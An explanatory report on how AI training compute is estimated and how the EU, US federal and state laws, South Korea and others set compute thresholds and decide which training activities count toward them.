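# Agreeing on compute metrics and thresholds across jurisdictions with different rules

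## What does it mean to count the compute behind an AI model?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta published in 2024, took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38 trillion trillion. Since 2023, lawmakers have used totals of about this size to decide which models need special attention. Export officials use a related measure, chip speed, to decide which chips companies may sell abroad. Governments do not all count in the same way, and they set different thresholds. This is inconvenient for companies that sell in several markets. It is a more serious obstacle for rival states that might one day want a shared limit, because they would first have to agree on what to count.

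### Work and speed

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP measure the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed, and the two are easy to confuse in print. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s its speed. A machine that performs a trillion operations per second would take about 317,000 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

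In *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim (2024) advised the European Union to keep the plain "FLOP" for totals to avoid confusion. He would have preferred the law to use the broader word "operations", since developers may one day train models with whole numbers instead of floating-point ones.

Speed is a property of hardware. The chip used most often in this field's calculations is the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company NVIDIA. A cluster is a group of chips networked closely enough to work on one training run, and clusters vary widely in size. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B and 2,048 H800s for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 H100s in one cluster in Memphis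 by July 2024. A rule can set a threshold for the training run's total compute, in FLOP, or for the cluster's speed, in FLOP/s. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, contained a threshold of each kind.

### From pre-training to use

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and human raters or an automatic check score each one to guide the next adjustment to the model. Inference is the computation used to run the finished model after release.

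Pre-training has usually taken most of the operations. Erben and colleagues put the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B at about 1% of the pre-training total, though they had to guess one of the inputs. For DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason at length, they cite about 20% of the whole compute budget for the work after pre-training, a share they say they probably would not have expected a year earlier. A single inference request takes very little compute, but over the life of a popular service the requests can add up to far more than the training did.

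Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run. European law counts more than that, and the rules differ on which stages to include in the total.

### Precision, peak performance and utilisation

The speed of a chip depends on how many bits it uses to represent each number. This is numerical precision. FP32 is a 32-bit format, FP16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses 8, and each halving typically lets the same chip do twice as many operations per second. A chip therefore has several peak speeds, one for each format, and a manufacturer's list needs careful reading. These are the figures that NVIDIA publishes for the main version of the H100, in trillions of FLOP per second (TFLOP/s), with a column added for what remains when the chip gets no help from sparsity:

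| Number format | Listed peak | Peak without sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 (a fast format for single-precision work) | 989 | about 495 |
| FP16 | 1,979 | about 989 |
| FP8 | 3,958 | 1,979 |

Sparsity means that the developer sets half of a model's numbers to zero in a fixed pattern so that the chip can skip them. According to a footnote in an earlier datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), the listed speeds assume sparsity and are halved without it. An ordinary training run in FP16 therefore has a ceiling of 989 TFLOP/s per chip, the figure the European Commission (2025) used for the H100 in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. Someone who copied 1,979 from the FP16 row would double the answer. NVIDIA's list also includes 989, but on the TF32 row, where it is the speed with sparsity.

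The Commission's guidelines count every operation the same, whether it uses 8-bit or 32-bit numbers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an association of large AI developers, recommends this too. Erben and colleagues justify it by noting that when two models have the same FLOP total, one in FP32 and one in FP16, the FP32 model performs only marginally better. Export controls on chips, however, do take bit length into account.

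No chip runs at its peak for a whole training run. Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a chip achieves, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Chips lose time moving data through memory and waiting for earlier calculations to finish.

### Two ways to estimate the total

A developer, or anyone with the right information, can estimate training compute from the hardware:

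C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak performance of one chip in FLOP/s at the precision in use, and U is the utilisation as a fraction. If the number of chips changes during the run, C is the sum of the formula's results for each period.

In a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds) at 35% utilisation, an H100 rated at 989 TFLOP/s performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A developer would need about 3,300 of these chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in that time, and about 33,000 to reach 10^26. Using more chips shortens the run, so the 100,000 chips in Memphis would reach 10^25 in a little over three days at the same utilisation.

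Utilisation (U) is the weak point of this calculation. The 10^25 FLOP run needs about 5,900 chips at 20% utilisation but fewer than 2,000 at 60%, with nothing else changed. If a developer reports chip-hours, the number of chips (N) and the training time (L) aren't needed separately. The Commission applied this method in one example to estimate that a language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but it had to assume 50% utilisation.

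The other estimate starts from the model's architecture and ignores the machines altogether:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeats. The formula suits large dense transformers. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and dense ones use every parameter on every token.

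The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token, with two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a research organisation's database of AI models, counts such a pair as two FLOP, to match the way chip makers report speed. The backward pass works out how to correct the parameters. For each layer of the network, the computer calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's input. The second result is needed to correct earlier layers. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the compute for the backward pass at about twice that of the forward pass.

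A model with 405 billion parameters passes 10^25 FLOP after processing about 4.1 trillion training tokens. But parameter count alone is a poor guide to total compute. In the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer ran it through about eleven times as much text.

The formula leaves out some of the computation in a transformer's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. The omitted computation grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10^25 with 4.06 × 10^25 from a fuller calculation, a gap of only about 6%. They warn that the formula would no longer be adequate if developers trained mainly on sequences of 100,000 tokens or more. The Commission tries to mark this limit by calling a model "large" when it has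 well over one parameter for every twelve tokens in its input context. Read literally, this excludes almost no models, since a context of 131,000 tokens would require only about 11,000 parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, P must be the number of active parameters.

Erben and colleagues had both estimates for 23 models, and the two differed on average by a factor of about 1.4. That is close enough to tell 10^25 from 10^26. But the Commission's guidelines ask developers for an estimate accurate to within 30%, and two people working in good faith from the same run could differ by more than that.

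### Why lawmakers chose it

Training compute is appealing largely for practical reasons. Both formulas work on a planned run as well as a finished one, so a developer can estimate the total before training begins, and a regulator can ask for precautions while they still help. Training compute is also a single number. Tests of ability go out of date, and a developer might lower a model's score on one without making the model less capable in general, whereas cutting compute tends to make the model worse. Heim adds that outsiders such as cloud companies could check compute usage without seeing the model.

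A training run with ten times the operations costs about ten times as much, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. At $1.80 an hour for an H100, a price that Heim assumed and called rather optimistic, the 10^25 run in the example above costs about $14 million in chip time, not counting salaries and experiments.

Counting compute matters little unless the count is connected to danger, and the evidence for that connection is less secure. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as training compute grows, following regular relationships known as scaling laws. What a model can do in practice also improves, but less predictably. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, and a little additional training can achieve a lot. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, a small model went from 45% to 68% on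 a test of school mathematics with about 2% more compute. Heim himself calls the link to capability and risk perhaps the most controversial part of the argument. He still regards compute as one of the best measures available, provided that lawmakers use it to select models for closer examination and base any judgement of danger on that examination.

A threshold can also serve other purposes. The mildest is to trigger scrutiny, by requiring developers who cross it to notify the government or share test results. The EU's AI Act goes further and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, though the developer may contest the classification. States could also agree to ban training runs above some total. Export controls limit chip sales, and their thresholds apply to the speed of the chip rather than the size of a training run. How accurate a compute count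 must be depends on the threshold's purpose. An estimate that is 40% too high results in one unnecessary report under a reporting rule, but it could lead to an accusation of cheating under a ban between rival states.

### What makes a figure auditable

A compute figure is auditable when another party can reproduce it from records or measurements. Checking a figure from the hardware formula requires the number and type of chips, the dates of the run, the precision and the utilisation logs. Checking one from the architecture formula requires the parameter count, the share of parameters active on each token, and the number and length of the training texts.

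Developers guard architecture records more closely than hardware records, which leads to disagreement about which method to prefer. Epoch AI counts operations from the architecture whenever it has the details, and the Frontier Model Forum also considers that method more precise. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators, mainly because it is simple, covers any training technique and exposes less of the developer's design. A rival government would have even less access to records. It might learn the number of chips and the dates from outside, but without knowing the utilisation, which could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, it could only place the total within a threefold range.

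In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every half hour. This makes the logs of individual chips unwieldy, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster. Even with full access, an auditor who works from these averages can repeat the developer's multiplication but still depends on the developer for the numbers that go into it.

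## Which laws use a training-compute threshold, and what does crossing it trigger?

The European Union, California, New York and South Korea all have laws that use training-compute thresholds. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the other three use 10^26. The legal consequences of crossing the thresholds differ more than the numbers do. In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but its developer can contest this. In California, a model above the threshold is covered by definition, while in South Korea it must also meet other conditions. The United States federal government used a 10^26 threshold for a little over a year before dropping it.

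### Europe's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A provider is anyone, wherever they are based, who develops such a model or has it developed and puts it on the European market under their own name. The Act's definition of these models contains nothing that a company could easily measure, so the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, proposed a test in its July 2025 guidelines. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission picked 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

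The test is only an indicator, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. In one of its examples, a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model that transcribes speech. The model meets the test's criteria because it produces text, but it is not a general-purpose model because it does only one thing. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP could still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding on providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce it.

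Crossing 10^23 mostly triggers documentation and disclosure duties. The provider must keep technical documentation for the regulator, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model free of charge under an open licence, with its parameters and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties but not the others.

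### The 10^25 presumption

The Act has a stricter regime for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This risk comes from the most capable models and could spread widely through the European market or harm public health, safety or fundamental rights. A model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act left the Commission to specify benchmarks for these capabilities later. In the meantime, under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

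The provider must then test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it poses. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The open-source exemptions no longer apply.

Providers have to reserve chips well ahead of a large pre-training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking its compute use during training and after release, because later training can bring the total over the threshold. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the provider estimated it. At that stage an auditor can inspect only the training plan, because there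 are no logs yet.

A provider that believes its model poses no systemic risk can argue so in the notification. The burden of proof is on the provider, which should submit benchmark results or, if training has not finished, forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the architecture, the number of parameters, the training data and anything else relevant to the model's capabilities. The arguments must be strong enough to call the presumption manifestly into question. Safety measures can't rebut the presumption. In the Commission's view, a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk, and the provider is required to have safeguards anyway.

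Contesting the classification doesn't pause the duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the threshold. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially after that. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends a draft decision so that the provider can respond.

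Rebutting the presumption will become easier or harder over time, even if the threshold stays the same. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds 10^25. A model at 1.5 × 10^25 was near the frontier in 2023, but its developer would have a much better case for exemption today, when the largest runs use more than ten times as much. The rebuttal procedure can therefore correct for an outdated threshold, but only one model at a time and at the provider's expense.

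The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must offer new reasons. If a provider crosses the threshold without notifying the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider.

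### Companies that modify someone else's model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another firm's model becomes a provider with its own duties if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Very few current modifications come close to the threshold. Even DeepSeek's further training for R1, which took a fifth of the total compute, used only a quarter as much as the earlier training, so an outside firm doing the same work on the same base model would have stayed under the threshold. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently qualify and describes the rule as forward-looking.

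If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. For someone adapting a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, the substitute is about four times stricter than the normal rule, which gives them a reason to find the original figure.

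A modifier that crosses the threshold with an ordinary model only has to document its own changes and the data it added. If the model is classified as having systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties, because the guidelines extend the presumption of high-impact capabilities to the modified version.

### Enforcement, and pressure to raise the number

Duties for providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. According to the journalist Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Later that month it asked companies about their safety and security measures. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026),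 it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies in October, including some from China. Such a request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach. The European Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, into compliance.

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without reopening the Act, by adopting a delegated act. This is a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by three months.

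MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission was then preparing to tell member states about its plan for an update. By April 2026 it still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

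Legislators could have changed the threshold themselves in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left Article 51 unchanged and kept the Commission's power to adjust the threshold. This fits MLex's earlier report that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from the wider simplification of EU digital rules. No delegated act appears to have followed, so the threshold remains 10^25.

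### The United States federal record

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a higher threshold and required less of companies that crossed it. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations had to report their plans to the federal government, along with how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, because of concern that even a fairly small model of this type might help someone design a pathogen.

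The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company whose model crossed the threshold therefore had to file a report, but the order did not require it to get permission to train or release the model. The order also made no finding about the model for the company to rebut.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a regulation that would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations that were under way or planned for the next six months. The Bureau never issued a final version. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025.

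The 10^26 threshold may have covered almost no models while it applied. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after the revocation, as the first model estimated to exceed 10^26. xAI presumably did much of the training before the revocation, so it may have owed the government a report. Otherwise, the reporting duty fell on companies planning runs of that size.

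A second federal use of 10^26 lasted an even shorter time. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department published in the last week of the Biden administration, dealt mainly with chip exports. It also controlled the export of model weights, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes the rule as using the 10^26 threshold to identify "controlled models". Developers would have needed a licence to send these models' weights to many countries, unless they had already published the weights openly. An error in counting training compute could have made an export illegal. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

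In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which kept the same threshold. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and would fine those who refused at least $1 million a day. Congress had not enacted a compute threshold by autumn 2026.

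### California and New York

California adopted the federal threshold and attached more requirements to it in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that can serve many purposes) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A developer that trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer and can't rebut that classification by showing that the model is weak. The law doesn't cover a developer whose models all fall below the threshold, even if one is dangerous, because no official has the power to designate models individually.

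The legislature added a revenue test. Any frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of its risk assessments. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The revenue test exempts smaller companies from the framework and summary requirements, including a start-up that rents enough chips for one very large run, so two companies could train identical models and face different duties.

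New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, if the process cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. Once the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties will run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois lawmakers have also worked on a frontier-model bill, SB 315.

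The threshold is harder to change in California than in the EU. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Both states' laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a threshold that the government sets by decree. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and because it is in the decree and not in the Act, the government can revise it without a vote in parliament.

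A system must also use the most advanced AI technology and pose risks serious enough to affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights on a wide scale. A Korean developer can thus exceed 10^26 and still fall outside the rule. The result is similar for a European provider that wins its rebuttal, but Korea includes the extra conditions in the definition itself. Companies covered by the rule must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for safety incidents and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT. When the law took effect, officials said that no Korean model yet met the conditions. The ministry can fine a company that disobeys a corrective order up to 30 million won, about $20,000, but it promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

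### China and the United Kingdom

China regulates AI without a compute threshold. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. These requirements depend on the service's audience and content, so a small model can need approval as easily as a large one.

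Some Chinese proposals do mention compute. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, recommends registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold. A draft AI law that a group of Chinese legal scholars circulated the same year would give special treatment to foundation models that reach a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. Neither text gives a number, so negotiators have no Chinese figure to compare with 10^25 or 10^26.

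The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before and after release under voluntary agreements with developers, so which models it tests depends on their cooperation and the institute's judgement.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Additional tests | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
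| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Generates text, speech, images or video; performs a wide range of tasks | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; notification within two weeks; safety duties | Provider may rebut; Commission may designate models below the line | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
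| EU guidelines, modified models | One third of the original model's compute | Modifier becomes a provider | Significant change to the model | Non-binding guidance |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Report to the federal government | None based on revenue | Ended January 2025 |
| US Commerce Department proposal | 10^26 operations | Quarterly reports | None based on revenue | Never final |
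| US AI Diffusion Rule, model weights | 10^26 operations | Export licence | Unpublished weights only | Commerce announced its rescission in May 2025 |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 operations | Federal testing before release | None based on revenue | Bill |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework for large developers | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
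| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 FLOP | Risk management and incident monitoring | Most advanced technology; serious and wide-ranging risk | In force since January 2026, with a grace period on fines |

### How many models are above each line

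Raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP reduces the number of models a regulator deals with from dozens to a handful. Epoch AI lists 33 models with at least 10^25 FLOP of training compute and another 22 that it thinks are below that line but can't confidently rule out. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and gives a probable range that starts at 5 × 10^25. The list ends with models from mid-2025, so the totals are higher by now. In July 2026 Epoch AI gave the largest known run as xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, which would be a third model above 10^26.

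Outsiders can't count the models above a threshold with much confidence, because many developers disclose little. Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. It gives no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but counts them because they perform well and their developers had enough chips. For others, it estimates training compute from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known totals, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

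Six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so an error within the Commission's 30% margin could put them on the other side of the European threshold. One of them is Inflection-2, whose developer reported 1.0 × 10^25; the European presumption applies only above that figure. Four of the 33 models come from Chinese companies, which face no compute threshold in China but would face the European one if they offered these models in Europe.

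Forecasts suggest that the number of models above both thresholds will grow rapidly. In 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by 2030. It extrapolated from past trends in spending, chip prices, the length of training runs and the way compute is spread across models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. For the EU's lower threshold of 10^23, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models in 2025 that were likely to be above it, fewer than half of which met its criteria for a notable model.

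All these counts depend on how one defines a separate model. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. The Commission would do the same, since it regards everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, before and after release.

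## Why can one training run get different totals under different rules?

The differences come mostly from work done before and after the main pre-training run. When the EU drafted the AI Act, this work hardly affected the total, because pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data (training data produced by an AI model). The rules treat these activities differently, and some rules don't mention them at all.

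### One run, three totals

Suppose a developer pre-trains a language model on 20,000 H100s for 90 days at 35% utilisation. At the chip's peak of 989 TFLOP/s, this run uses about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then uses 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, including the compute for generating the model's practice answers. Before pre-training, it had also used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to generate training texts with one of its older models, and it keeps those texts private.

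Counting only the pre-training gives 5.4 × 10^25. California's SB 53 also counts any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, which brings the total to 7.9 × 10^25. The method that Erben and colleagues recommended to the EU gives the same total. The European Commission adds the compute for the private texts and arrives at 10.9 × 10^25.

Whether a 10^26 threshold applies to this model therefore depends on the counting rule. The run is about a fifth below the threshold under California's rule, but it would be 9% above if California counted as the Commission does. Inspectors from the two governments could agree on every figure in the logs and still disagree about whether the run exceeds 10^26. In South Korea, which has the same threshold, the result would depend on how the ministry interprets "cumulative".

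In Europe the choice of counting rule makes no difference to this model, because all three totals are far above the 10^25 threshold. It would matter if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, because the model would then be above it by the Commission's count and below it by theirs.

A cost test has the same problem. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered only models whose compute cost more than $100 million, apart from some distilled models. At the $1.80 an hour that Heim assumed for an H100, the pre-training in this example costs about $78 million. Adding reinforcement learning at the same price per operation raises the cost to about $114 million.

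### Europe's broad count and its narrow one

Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the AI Act, defines cumulative compute as the computation used for activities and methods meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment. Examples include pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. An annex gives examples of compute to include and exclude. The Commission did not attempt a complete list because training methods vary too much and change too quickly.

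The European Commission uses this broad count to decide whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP. For general-purpose models without systemic risk, it uses a narrower count, which covers only the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. So a European developer may need two totals for the same model. If it uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP for training and 5 × 10^22 for generating private data, its narrow total is below the 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models, but its broad total is 1.3 × 10^23. The one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model also uses the broad count if the original model has systemic risk and the narrow count if it doesn't.

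### The test that the EU's experts proposed

Erben and colleagues started from the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*. The Forum treats training compute as a useful stand-in for capability until direct measures mature, and as one of several possible triggers for testing a model. It prefers the architecture formula, which covers the tokens a model trains on but leaves out the compute the developer used to generate them or run earlier experiments. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to do the counting, so they have an obvious interest in having fewer things to count.

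Erben and colleagues considered the Forum's method a good baseline with industry support, but thought it needed additions to cover everything that "cumulative" implies. They proposed that regulators count any computation for which the answer to either of these questions is yes:

1. Does it directly update the parameters of the final model?
2. Does it create inputs that are specific to the model and depend on the model's current state?

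Ordinary training passes the test on the first question. The other question covers methods such as self-play, which Erben and colleagues illustrate with AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, some 540 times the roughly 10^11 FLOP used to train on the resulting position. The search changed no parameters, but they count its compute because it produced examples suited to the program's strength at that moment, which would have been much less useful for training a different program.

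Reinforcement learning for language models works in a similar way, since the model learns from answers it has just generated. A rule that counted only the parameter updates could miss most of the compute. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether that covers generating the answers. The 7.9 × 10^25 in the example includes the compute for generating them, on the assumption that SB 53 counts it.

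To limit paperwork, the study proposes letting developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together take less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. The reinforcement learning in the example is 32% of the 7.9 × 10^25, so the developer would have to track it. DeepSeek's work on R1, at about 20%, would have been borderline. The study concedes that this exemption has a weakness, because a technique that uses little compute can still add abilities that matter for safety.

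### The rules item by item

California's column is short because the legislature defined the total in one sentence. New York's amended law follows California's closely.

| Activity | Commission's broad count | Erben and colleagues' proposal | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, including the model's practice answers | Counts |
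| Generating private synthetic data | Counts | Left out if other developers could reuse the data | Not mentioned |
| Samples generated and then discarded | Count if the developer trains on others from the same batch | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Left out | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Merging the weights of related models | Compute behind all the weights | Shared base once, plus each model's extra training | Not mentioned |
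| Building one model from several existing ones | Compute behind all the weights | Largest model only | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Left out | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Left out | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | Left out | Left out, unless the two models train each other | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests that don't change the model | Left out | Left out | Not mentioned |

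The European Commission counts safety training toward a model's compute total because it changes the model's parameters, but leaves out evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) because they only diagnose problems. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, since it is often hard to separate from training that makes the model more capable, and can itself make the model both safer and more capable.

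### The dispute over synthetic data

The main disagreement is between the Commission and the experts it consulted. The Commission tells providers to count the compute used to generate any synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples they discard. If a model writes 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the provider needed all of them to find those 10.

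Whether a rule counts discarded samples can determine whether a training run exceeds a threshold. Suppose the developer in the example kept only the best tenth of the texts its older model generated. Generating the texts it kept would have taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A rule that excluded the discarded texts would give a total of 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below 10^26, while the Commission's total would stay above it at 10.9 × 10^25.

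The Commission had little legal room to exclude synthetic data generation, because Recital 111 names it. There is also a good technical argument for counting it. Erben and colleagues describe research on school mathematics in which a model previously needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on the test. After fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data, a model with only 125 million parameters scored 63%. Much of the compute behind such a result may have gone into generating the data, and a count that starts with training would miss it.

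Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommended leaving reusable synthetic data out, for several reasons:

- The data keeps its value after the training run. A developer can store it, sell it or train other models on it, so generating it resembles compiling a dataset more than training a model.
- The compute per useful sample has no fixed value. One developer may keep one answer in ten and another one in a hundred, so two identical datasets can have very different totals.
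- An auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, or which model wrote it.
- Developers often don't know the figure themselves. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers, came from 17 different models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their compute.
- A company that generates data in-house would have a higher total than one that buys the same data from a supplier.

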